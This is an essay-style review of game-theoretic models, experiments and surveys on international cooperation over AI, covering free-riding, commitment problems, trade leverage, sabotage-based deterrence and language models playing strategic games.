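When the outcome depends on the weakest effort, the game is a stag hunt, and the difficulty is trust rather than free-riding. Hirshleifer found that states or individuals undersupply such goods less severely than goods that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, and that the shortfall is worst when the outcome depends on the best effort. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, by Harrison and Hirshleifer, reports laboratory results consistent with these findings.

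Barrett is more hopeful about single best efforts, since one willing state is enough. If the effort costs 3, one of the five powers has reason to pay for it, but if it costs 6, none will pay alone, although together they would gain 25. Barrett expects states to pool their money in the second case, as European countries did for the particle physics laboratory CERN.

Alignment research, which seeks ways to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, looks like a single best effort because one breakthrough could serve everyone, and AI Impacts (2016) classifies it that way. But a polio vaccine discovered in one country cannot eradicate the disease until every country uses it, and the same may be true of an alignment technique. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) lists reasons why a laboratory or state might not use published safety research: it may not notice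 the work, may lack the skill to apply it, or may have no time to adapt it to a different system. It is also unclear how much alignment research will consist of breakthroughs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) leaves open how much of the work safety requires will be basic and how much incremental, and incremental work depends more on the sum of efforts.

Containing dangerous models looks like a weakest-link problem. A single well-intentioned developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe, according to the course provider AI Safety Fundamentals. Barrett's discussion of bioterrorism suggests that states may respond to such a problem by spending less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, because they can't rely on others to prevent an attack. If such defences work well against AI, one escaped or stolen model will do limited harm, and safety will depend less on the most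 careless state.

A pause is the hardest to classify. Barrett later added a category, "mutual restraint", for goods that states supply by not doing something, such as not using nuclear weapons. AI Impacts uses it for agreements not to seize the benefits of superintelligence. But the category doesn't settle how different states' restraint combines. If every project adds its own chance of disaster, safety depends on the powers' combined restraint, and a pause by four out of five still removes much of the danger. If only the most advanced system is dangerous, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety depends on the least restrained power, and a partial pause may only change who causes the disaster.

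If safety depends on the sum of all the powers' efforts, an agreement must penalize free-riding. If it depends on the weakest effort, the agreement must convince every power that the rest will comply, which is harder when nobody knows how much restraint is enough. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) reports experiments in which this kind of uncertainty did the most harm to weakest-link goods, because no one could make up for a low contributor.

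### Free-riding on research, restraint and enforcement

Free-riding on safety research is the least harmful kind, because a state that uses another's safety technique without paying for it still makes its own systems safer, which benefits everyone. The harm is that states and companies spend too little on this research because others will share the benefits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes funding it through a joint international project. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming* accepts that some states would free-ride on such a project and concludes that others should pay anyway.

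Free-riding on restraint can undo that restraint. When some countries cut pollution, polluting industries become more competitive elsewhere, an effect that Barrett calls trade leakage. Blomquist and colleagues warn of a similar "regulatory flight", in which AI developers move to places with lighter rules. The host gains jobs and data centres and still benefits from whatever safety remains. A state without any frontier developers can also free-ride by adopting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and letting its companies use them in ways that restrained powers forbid. Governments may anticipate such losses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the trade-off between safety measures and national AI capabilities may be sharper for countries that think others aren't taking comparable measures.

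Suppose one of the five powers stays out, and enough development moves there to cancel 40% of the safety that the others' restraint produces. The four restrained powers then each gain 2.4 but give up 3, so a treaty of four is no longer worthwhile. But a treaty of all five becomes easier to keep, because the others would abandon restraint if one left. A power that leaves can then expect 0 instead of 2, provided the others react before it has profited much. Severe leakage therefore replaces the problem of free-riding with the problem of getting everyone to join at once.

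Enforcement is a public good too, as the title of *International Treaty Enforcement as a Public Good* indicates. Suppose all five powers have agreed to restrain themselves and one cheats, so that each of the others loses 1. One of them could bring the cheat back into line with sanctions, but would lose 1.5 by imposing them. The sanctions would save the four powers 4 in total but save the one imposing them only 1, so each would rather leave the job to another. The eurozone countries had a mechanism for punishing members that broke their common budget rules, but it collapsed when members challenged it in 2003.

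A state can also avoid punishment for cheating on an agreement by never joining it. Barrett therefore thinks the real limit on international cooperation is the difficulty of deterring free-riders, rather than that of enforcing compliance among members. Research on AI has not settled whether states can overcome this limit. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a literature review, found that papers on AI races largely agree that competition undermines safety, and disagree mainly about whether cooperation can be made credible and enforceable.

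### Whether two powers are enough

These free-riding problems may matter less for AI than for the climate, because two states and a few suppliers dominate the most advanced development. Suppose the United States and China each receive 2 of the 5 units of benefit from every act of restraint, and three smaller powers share the last unit. Neither large power will restrain itself alone, since it would give up 3 units to gain 2. If both do, each gains 4 units and gives up 3, for a net gain of 1. The smaller powers gain about 0.67 each without restraining themselves, but their free-riding does no harm, because the agreement doesn't need them.

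Enforcement is simpler as well. If China cheats, the United States gets −1 by continuing to cooperate and 0 by stopping, so its threat to stop is credible. It also cannot leave the punishment to another country. Barrett notes that severe punishments can always be credible in two-country agreements of this kind. The few companies that make advanced chips could also refuse to supply states that stay outside the agreement, if their governments agreed to bear the lost sales.

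When power is concentrated in two large states, fewer states have to agree, but the rivalry between those two remains, with all the difficulties of the two-player models. They are also the states with the most to lose if the other cheats.

The argument also assumes that outsiders can't undo much of the safety that the two powers' restraint provides. With the numbers above, the agreement stops being worthwhile once outsiders cancel a quarter of that safety, because its benefit then falls from 4 to 3, which only equals what the two powers give up by restraining themselves.

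In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) treats the number of relevant actors as large and growing. He counts states, companies, universities and open-source communities, and acknowledges that counting so broadly is his choice. But he also says that advancing the frontier remains very expensive, while copying and using existing capabilities costs less, and that cost is falling. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose strong reasoning results and release of smaller models in early 2025 suggested that a lead in AI can be short-lived.

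How much this weakens the case for a two-power agreement depends on how capable a system must be to be dangerous. If only systems beyond today's frontier are dangerous, a pause by the two leaders also slows the outsiders, who would have no newer American or Chinese models to copy. They would catch up with the frontier, but would need far more money and computing power to go beyond it. If systems at today's level are dangerous, falling costs will eventually put them within many states' reach. If the cost of matching a given system fell tenfold a year, a model that took $1 billion to build would cost $10 million to match two years later.

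Open-weight models shorten this delay, because a state that downloads one doesn't have to train it, and no later agreement can recall the copies. Washington and Beijing could therefore restrain new frontier systems for a while without many other states, but they would need more partners as those states became more capable. They would need those partners from the start to restrain dangerous models already in circulation.

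## Models of bargaining: promises that cannot be trusted and dependence that can be exploited

Two powers may fail to reach an agreement even if both want one, each can observe the other perfectly, and nobody else needs to join. If one of them expects to be much stronger later, the other will find it hard to believe its promise not to use that strength. Trade raises a similar problem, because a state that relies on a partner's chips or minerals has to trust the partner not to exploit that dependence later.

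### Why a rising power's promise is worth little

The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war is destructive, there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. He gave two main reasons why rational governments may fail to reach one. They may hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve to get better terms, or they may face a commitment problem.

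Suppose two states share benefits worth 100 a year. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would destroy a fifth of the benefits for good and give the winner the rest, so each can expect 40 a year from fighting now. Next year, new technology will raise one state's chance of winning to 90%. From then on, that state will accept no less than the 72 a year it could expect from fighting, which leaves its rival at most 28.

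If both states value each year at 95% of the year before, attacking now is worth 800 to the declining state. Waiting is worth at most 632, even if the rising state hands over all 100 in the first year. So the declining state attacks, although a permanent even split would have been worth 1,000 to each state. The rising state would promise that split, but a year later it could get more by breaking the promise.

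Nobody in this example lies, misjudges the odds or wants a war. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later more than it fears an attack. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody would have expected it to keep the promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he doesn't think it caused the war by itself.

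Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that large, rapid shifts in power break such bargains. If the rising state's chance of winning grew by 10 percentage points a year for four years, that state could compensate its rival for longer. Waiting would then be worth up to 827, and peace could hold.

The incentive to attack also depends on how destructive war is. In this example, where the odds start even, attacking is never worthwhile if war destroys more than a third of the benefits, and a nuclear war would surely destroy more than that. But this assumes that war will be just as destructive after the shift. If AI let the leader win without losses, the leader could leave its rival with nothing, and the rival would do better to attack before the shift even if war destroyed almost 90% of the benefits.

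*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the loser of a winner-takes-all race can't retaliate. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, fear of retaliation makes waiting safe. The assumption is strong because a state would need to be confident of stopping nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons, and nobody knows whether AI could provide that confidence.

There are other reasons to doubt that states would go to war over AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that destroying a rival's programme may not be feasible. It would also be strange to attack a nuclear-armed state over research that looks harmless. The first reason will weaken if AI keeps improving, but the other two may not.

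The commitment problem also affects bargains over things that make a state stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Advanced chips pose the same problem, since a state that supplies them in a settlement gives its rival more power to reopen it. Powell, drawing on later work by Fearon, shows that such concessions need not lead to war if each one shifts power only slightly. This favours releasing chips in small batches rather than all at once.

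### Making the promise believable

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States, if it gained a decisive lead in AI, could convince other states that it would not threaten their survival. They identify two obstacles. Penalties that look large today may seem trivial to a government with overwhelming power. And the officials who made the promise may leave office or change their minds.

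A president could make a public vow, so that breaking it would damage the country's reputation. But American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. An aggressive government could also make the vow, wait until it had the lead, and then break it. So Patell and Guest also look for measures that would make it difficult or impossible to attack other states' sovereignty, though many of these depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

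The promise can be less credible if the rival is unsure how much danger it faces. Suppose Chinese leaders see an even chance that AI can give one state a decisive advantage, an even chance that the United States would then get it first, and an even chance that the United States would use that advantage against China. They would put the overall danger at one in eight. An imperfect promise might lower that enough to make a preventive attack unattractive. The promise also needs to last only until China catches up or finds another source of strength.

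### Cooperation with an end date

States often keep agreements that nobody can enforce, because they would lose future cooperation if they cheated. Suppose two powers each gain 1 a year from trade, and either could exploit the other's dependence for a one-time gain of 12, after which trade would end for good. If each values a gain next year at 95% of the same gain this year, the future trade is worth 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ and so on, which adds up to 19. That is more than 12, so both keep cooperating.

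Suppose the relationship has only a 90% chance of surviving each year. Each further year is then worth 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, times as much as the one before, and future trade is worth only about 5.9. Both states now gain by cheating, even though each year of trade is as profitable as before. Cooperation holds only if the relationship has at least a 97% chance of surviving each year.

This is why a plan to end dependence can weaken cooperation long before the dependence ends. If both states know that trade will stop in ten years, the remaining trade is worth about 7.6, and each would rather cheat and take the 12. A more distant end date can also undermine cooperation, because once fewer than 20 years remain, the rest of the trade is worth less than 12. Each state expects the other to cheat by then, and so has reason to cheat first.

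A state that opens its own mines or chip factories may only want to protect itself, but it gives its partner a reason to use its leverage before it disappears. The new mines and factories do eventually help. If they cut the gain from exploitation from 12 to 5, cooperation is worth keeping even with a 90% chance of survival, because 5.9 is more than 5. The danger is greatest between the announcement and the first deliveries, when the partner knows its leverage will end but the state is still as dependent as before.

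In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2014), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that dependence encourages peace while states expect trade to continue, and war when they expect to lose it. Japan, which relied heavily on American oil, attacked the United States in 1941 after Washington cut off the supply. By this reasoning, the volume of trade between two AI-dependent powers is a poor guide to the risk of conflict unless one also knows how long each expects the trade to last.

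Repetition also does less to sustain cooperation when one side can eliminate the other. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of ending cooperation can't deter the first shot, because the victim would be dead and unable to carry it out. Similarly, the prospect of losing trade may deter a state from withholding chips, but it would do much less to deter a state that expected AI to eliminate its rival as a power.

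### How dependence becomes leverage

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman studied how Nazi Germany gained influence over its smaller neighbours in south-eastern Europe. A country that sells much of its output to one large buyer suffers badly if that buyer leaves, while the buyer may hardly notice. The buyer has power because it can stop a trade that benefits both countries.

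Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye refined this idea in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). They distinguished sensitivity, how much a disruption hurts a state before it changes its policies, from vulnerability, how much the disruption still hurts after the state has adjusted as well as it can. Two countries that import the same share of their oil may be equally sensitive to a cut-off. But if one can switch to domestic wells at moderate cost, only the other is very vulnerable. Asymmetric vulnerability, a relationship in which a break would hurt one side much more than the other, therefore depends on what substitutes are available as well as how much the two sides trade.

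These theories mostly concern pairs of states. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) instead looked at networks, such as international finance and the internet, in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can deny others access (the chokepoint effect). It can also gather information from the traffic (the panopticon effect, named after a prison designed so that guards can watch every inmate).

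In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner explains why a hub is harder to escape than a single trading partner. A country that dislikes one buyer can look for another, but a bank that leaves the main payments network loses contact with all the banks that stay. He also suggests that such networks grow partly because the states at their centre don't at first notice the power this gives them. Private companies build the hubs, and other countries join without much suspicion, though they are warier of pipelines owned by a foreign government.

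American chip and cloud companies grew in much the same way. Now that the US government has used its authority over them, foreign customers have reason to look for alternatives, though these take a long time to build. Drezner expects networks that require very large investments to be hard to replace, and chip factories are among the most expensive in the world.

Surveillance through hubs could help an AI agreement as well as undermine it. A government with authority over the large cloud companies might learn who was renting enough compute to train a frontier model, and so could detect some breaches. But a rival that knew this would move its most sensitive work elsewhere, and would have a reason to do so even if it intended to comply.

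### Investments that a partner can exploit

Once a country has made investments that tie it to a partner, the partner can exploit that dependence by demanding concessions. Economists call this hold-up. When hold-up would be easy, the country sometimes avoids those investments, so the dependence never develops.

Suppose a state can spend 10 on data centres that will provide services worth 16 with a foreign supplier's parts and software, but only 2 without them. Once the data centres are built, the supplier can threaten to withhold the parts and software, which would destroy 14 of the value. If the two split that amount, the state pays the supplier 7 and keeps 9, which is less than it spent. The state therefore doesn't build, and the two lose a joint gain of 6. The supplier loses a sale that it would have been glad to make on honest terms, because it can't prove that it would keep to them.

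Carnegie (2014), in *States Held Hostage*, applies this to relations between governments, which may demand political concessions instead of money. She argues that states forgo productive investments for fear of such demands, and that international institutions therefore most help states that would otherwise find it hardest to cooperate. On this view, an institution covering chips or cloud services would help the United States and China more than it would help the United States and Canada.

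In *WTO Membership as a Commitment Strategy* (2015), Carnegie argues that the World Trade Organization, for example, makes promises more credible by increasing what a government loses if it breaks them. If the supplier in the numerical example would lose more than 7 by breaking the WTO's terms, the threat would not be worth making and the state would build. But the WTO's rules contain an exception for national security, which is how governments usually justify restrictions on advanced chips. Carnegie also finds that when institutions limit coercion in one policy area, governments shift it to others. A rule against withholding chips might therefore lead a government to apply pressure through visas, finance or military aid.

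### When dependence restrains and when it tempts

Whether a trade relationship restrains both states or tempts the stronger to exploit the weaker depends largely on how quickly each can find a substitute. In the table, each state loses 10 a month after a break in trade until it finds a replacement.

| Time each state needs to find a replacement | Cost of a break | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both need 24 months | 240 each | Both have strong reasons to avoid a break |
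| Both need 3 months | 30 each | Neither has much leverage or much to lose |
| One needs 3 months, the other 24 | 30 and 240 | The first can demand concessions |

In the last case, the state that can adjust quickly could demand a concession worth 100, and its partner would rather concede than lose 240. The threat is believable because the state making it would lose 30 by carrying it out and may persuade its partner to concede. Total dependence is greater here than when both can adjust in three months, but the relationship is more dangerous for the weaker state. These cases look the same in measures of how much two powers trade.

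Equal vulnerability restrains both states only if each can still retaliate after the other has acted. A military strike can destroy the weapons needed to retaliate, but an American ban on chip exports doesn't close any Chinese refineries, so China can still respond by withholding rare earths. Neither side gains much by acting first unless it has stockpiled enough to outlast the other. Stockpiling can therefore weaken this mutual restraint, even though it looks purely defensive.

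A state can use the threat of a full cut-off only once if the cut-off drives the victim to build its own supply. Drezner's example is China's restriction of rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, which seems to have worked at the time but weakened China's leverage in the long run. A state therefore has reason to save such a threat until the victim's dependence is about to end anyway, and to use it then.

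A government that approves exports licence by licence can make smaller demands repeatedly. Suppose that in the earlier trade example the stronger state takes an extra 0.3 a year from its partner. The partner still gains 0.7 and may prefer that to paying for a substitute, while the stronger state has more reason than before to keep trading. This arrangement can remain stable for a long time, but the weaker state is unlikely to see it as cooperation and has good reason to expect the demands to grow.

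### Threatening to sabotage a dash for superintelligence

If rivals cannot trust a leading state's promise to hold back, they could threaten to sabotage any bid for a decisive lead, as in Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend and develop the proposal. They mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement. States would discuss what they consider intolerable, respond in steps so that the other side could back down, and accept inspections. States would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals saw a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the temptation to attack comes from the race itself, and that agreed steps and warnings would make it less dangerous.

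Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage is strong enough to deter a state. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, argue that a state which stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well try. If an attempt uses resources worth 10, success is worth 100 and sabotage works 80% of the time, the expected gain from trying is still 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. Sabotage would have to work more than 90% of the time to deter the attempt.

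*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reaches a similar conclusion. MIRI favours halting the development of superintelligence. The essay argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project, and reports that in war games the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other without stopping either programme. To deter a determined state, the other side would have to threaten something other than the AI project. In the example, a further loss of more than 10 would be enough, but attacks on other targets are much more likely to escalate.

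Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can be useful without stopping AI development. It could make a state spend resources on defence and steer it away from the most dangerous methods. If a slower, supervised programme worth 30 would not provoke sabotage, a state would choose it over a dash worth 10. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect deterrence to slow progress rather than stop it permanently. This benefit is smaller than the comparison with nuclear deterrence suggests, but it could still give safety research more time.

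The harder problem is deciding when to act. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack crosses an unmistakable line. AI takes over research gradually, and MIRI expects states to advance in steps too small to justify a response. Once AI is recursively improving itself, a rival may have only days or weeks to react. The rival would need inspections to see this coming, but the proposal relies on the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily.

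Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without exact thresholds. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a country would notice its power grid failing but might not notice that a rival had automated its research.

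Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks the proposal misreads the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas the proposed deterrence depends on constant readiness to strike first. He doubts that either state could hit the hundreds of relevant targets without using nuclear weapons, and fears that each would watch the other so anxiously that a false alarm could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that sabotage is preemptive and say that critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of retaliation. Their reply addresses the objection that the proposal needs a secure second strike, but not the concern about false alarms.

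Mazarr proposes that both states promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make those projects harder to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also propose deterring conflict through resilience. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid such protection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think partial protection is particularly dangerous, because if projects became immune to cyberattack and other covert sabotage, states could threaten them only with missile strikes.

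Much of this disagreement is about how quickly AI will shift power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. If so, no single step will be large enough to justify an attack, as in Powell's account of gradual change, and well-protected projects will make both sides safer. Hendrycks and Khoja fear a sudden leap, in which case a protected project could look like preparation for a shift so large that a rival would rather attack than wait. Sabotage also harms the attacker far less than war would, so if it works and doesn't escalate, much smaller shifts could provoke it. Because sabotage only delays a project, the attacker would probably have to repeat it, risking escalation each time.

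## Experiments, simulations and surveys

The models in the previous sections assume that governments identify their interests and act on them. Experiments can test whether people facing similar incentives behave as the models predict.

### Paying to avert a shared loss

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an experiment that many later ones build on. Six players each received €40, and in each of ten rounds they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money. Most groups fell short. Even when the chance of loss was 90%, only about half succeeded, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*. That paper repeated the experiment with players of unequal wealth and found that they divided the burden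 unfairly.

A player who pays an equal share of the €120 keeps €20. A player who gives nothing to a group that fails keeps, on average, €4 if the risk is 90%, €20 if it is 50% and €36 if it is 10%. Players are therefore better off failing when the risk is 10%. When the risk is 90%, failure costs them much more, but each player would do best by giving nothing while the other five paid €24 each.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports more success in an experiment with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought fewer than 150, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, though neither was binding.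 Eight of the ten groups that played under these rules reached 150. The other two failed because one member of each bought far fewer chips than promised.

When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. But when the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, no group bought enough to be safe. Nine of the ten faced certain disaster, and the tenth had a 93% chance of it.

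Uncertainty about the line turns the game from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If the line is known to be 150 and the other nine players buy 15 chips each, the last player saves €6 by buying none but loses €15 to the disaster and €0.75 in chip payments, so buying 15 is better. If the line could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the €0.05 chip payment, but the chip costs €1. The ten players together gain €2 from each such chip, so all would be better off if everyone bought 20, yet each does better by buying fewer.

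Not knowing the line also made promises unreliable. Students who didn't know it pledged slightly more than those who did (15.8 chips each compared with 14.7), but their groups then bought only 77 chips on average, about half of what they had pledged.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how much uncertainty cooperation can survive. They compared five ranges of uncertainty, with ten groups of ten students for each. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges match those from 2012 and are probably the same data. With these payoffs, the last chips are worth their price to the buyer only if the range is less than about 15.8 chips wide.

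| Chips needed to avert the loss | Groups certain to avert it | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

The six groups that fell short in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the third row, every group was certain to suffer the loss. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 led more students to keep their word but saved no group. Narrowing it further, from 20 to 10, saved several.

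This is discouraging for AI, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before it becomes dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing assumes that both rivals know the safety threshold. If they don't, better research on dangerous capabilities may do little for cooperation until it locates the threshold quite precisely. Governments also don't know how likely each possible threshold is. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that groups did especially badly when they lacked this information. Groups did better when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

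*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also found that talking improved results, even in culturally mixed groups, mainly because cooperative players kept contributing when the group fell behind. Talking had no effect on genuine free riders.

Barrett and Dannenberg recommend deterring free-riding with penalties such as trade restrictions, instead of relying on fear of the catastrophe. Negotiators can choose the threshold at which a penalty applies, such as an amount of computing power, even if nobody knows whether the danger starts there. The parties would still need to be able to detect when someone crossed it.

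The success of the groups that didn't know the size of the loss may not apply to AI, because even the smallest loss, €10, was worth paying €6 to avoid. Governments disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and a government that considers the risk small is more like Milinski's players who faced a 10% risk of loss and had no financial reason to pay.

Students buying chips also had no enemies in the group. These experiments probably make cooperation look easier than it would be between the United States and China, because a student who contributed too much only lost cash, while a state that holds back may give power to a rival. On the other hand, Barrett and Dannenberg's students made only one final decision, whereas states can inspect one another, retaliate and renegotiate over many years.

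### People in a simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play in pairs as competing companies developing a technology, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. A player who won or tied could then lose everything, with a probability that rose with their share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

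Players had a strong incentive to choose unsafe development. Against a rival that always played safe, a player could win the whole prize by making just one unsafe choice in nine rounds, with at most a 10% risk of losing it. But if both players chose unsafe development throughout and the maximum risk was 90%, each could expect about 7 units, compared with 59 if both had played safe.

Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how carefully people played when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%, though they had expected more caution at the higher risk. A separate test of willingness to take risks did not predict who would play unsafe.

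The rival's last move did matter. When a player was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both had played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant and lost significance when the analysis left out players' opening moves. After a round in which the player had been unsafe and the rival safe, the estimated odds of an unsafe choice rose slightly with the player's lead.

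Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. If people do copy their rivals, a single visible breach could start a race between two powers that would otherwise both have kept to an agreement, as in a stag hunt.

The risk in this experiment fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe could also hit the state that held back. Players also saw their rival's move right after each round, so the experiment can't show how people behave when cheating stays hidden for months, or whether better monitoring would restrain them. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing monitoring, commitments and coordinated slowdowns next.

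### Language models as players

Researchers can also have AI models play the games, which is cheap enough that they can test thousands of situations. For *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios based on six simple games. In one scenario, a defence minister must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment while a rival faces the same choice. They gave the scenarios to 15 language models, most of them released in 2025, and paired each model with a copy of itself.

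The pairs reached the best joint outcome in 61% of scenarios, including 47% of prisoner's dilemmas and 57% of stag hunts. Models differed widely in the prisoner's dilemmas, where Claude 4.5 Opus reached the cooperative outcome 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. Wording also mattered. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models defected about 91% of the time.

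They then told six of the models that some institution was in place. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side had the largest effect, raising the share of best joint outcomes from 62% to about 93%. Binding contracts raised it by only three percentage points. Contracts made outcomes worse in Chicken, a game in which each side wants the other to give way and both suffer badly if neither does. The share of Chicken games in which neither side gave way rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with non-binding messages, because models that expected the other side to give way often did not do so themselves.

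*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) simulated American pressure on Denmark to give up Greenland. Eight AI models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games of five rounds each. In the English-language games, 10.7% of moves were escalatory (for example, military threats or economic pressure) when the prompt was neutral, compared with 28.6% when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility.

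With a prompt about international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, the figure was 10.9%. Adl and Williams conclude that legal norms can offset the effect of coercion. But they tested the legal prompt in separate games, without the coercive prompt, and escalation was no lower than under the neutral prompt. The comparison shows that coercive language makes models more aggressive, but not that legal language reduces escalation.

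Adl and Williams found less escalation when they cast Russia as a spoiler that benefits from division among the allies (16.1%, compared with 22.2% without a spoiler), although they had expected more. They suggest that a visible spoiler may lead the others to show restraint and turn to institutions. If AI agreements worked the same way, one power's open refusal to cooperate might bring the remaining members closer together instead of causing them to give up.

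These data may be too weak to support that conclusion. Adl and Williams classify only 2,185 of their 3,615 game files as real runs of language models. Another 1,160 are mock runs, produced by a program that stood in for the models, and the origin of the remaining 270 is uncertain. The English-language games used for the spoiler result still include 317 of the mock runs and 70 of the uncertain ones. If these are spread unevenly between the two conditions, they could account for part of the six-point gap.

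Even with clean data, simulations like these would be poor forecasts of what governments will do. Language models have learned from many accounts of arms races, crises and the prisoner's dilemma, and may repeat what people usually write about them. The models also respond only to a prompt, without a government's need to consider voters, generals and its own future. Because cooperation ranges from 2% to 98% depending on the model, the results are better evidence about the models than about rivalry between states. They would be more directly relevant if governments asked such models for advice in a crisis, since the choice of model or the wording of the question could then affect what a government did.

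War games with people don't have the problem of training text, but the organisers decide what the players know and which moves they can make. Sabotage may have been common in the games MIRI described partly because the scenario made it easy.

### Opinion in the United States and China

Americans broadly support limits on AI, at least in principle. Roussel and colleagues cite an October 2025 publication by the Future of Life Institute in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns on the issue, but other polls also found widespread concern. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, 61% of Americans believed AI posed risks to humanity. In 2023, about 60% supported a six-month pause.

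Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% or more.

Students at elite Chinese universities were less keen on a pause than the American public. In 2024, the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* reported that about 43% of the students opposed stopping large-scale AI development worldwide for at least six months, while 35% supported it. But 61% thought AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, according to another account of the *Survey*. The difference in opinion on a pause may have as much to do with comparing elite students with the general public as with nationality.

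The Chinese and American publics don't trust each other's countries much. China Pulse's *Threat and Opportunity* (2026) reports that 73% of 2,506 Chinese people surveyed between October 2025 and January 2026 saw the United States as a threat. OPB's *Chinese public is divided over whether to seek global dominance* (2025) describes an earlier poll in which only 17% saw the United States as a friend. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, measured trust in China from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), and the average was 2.90 in what appears to be the American sample.

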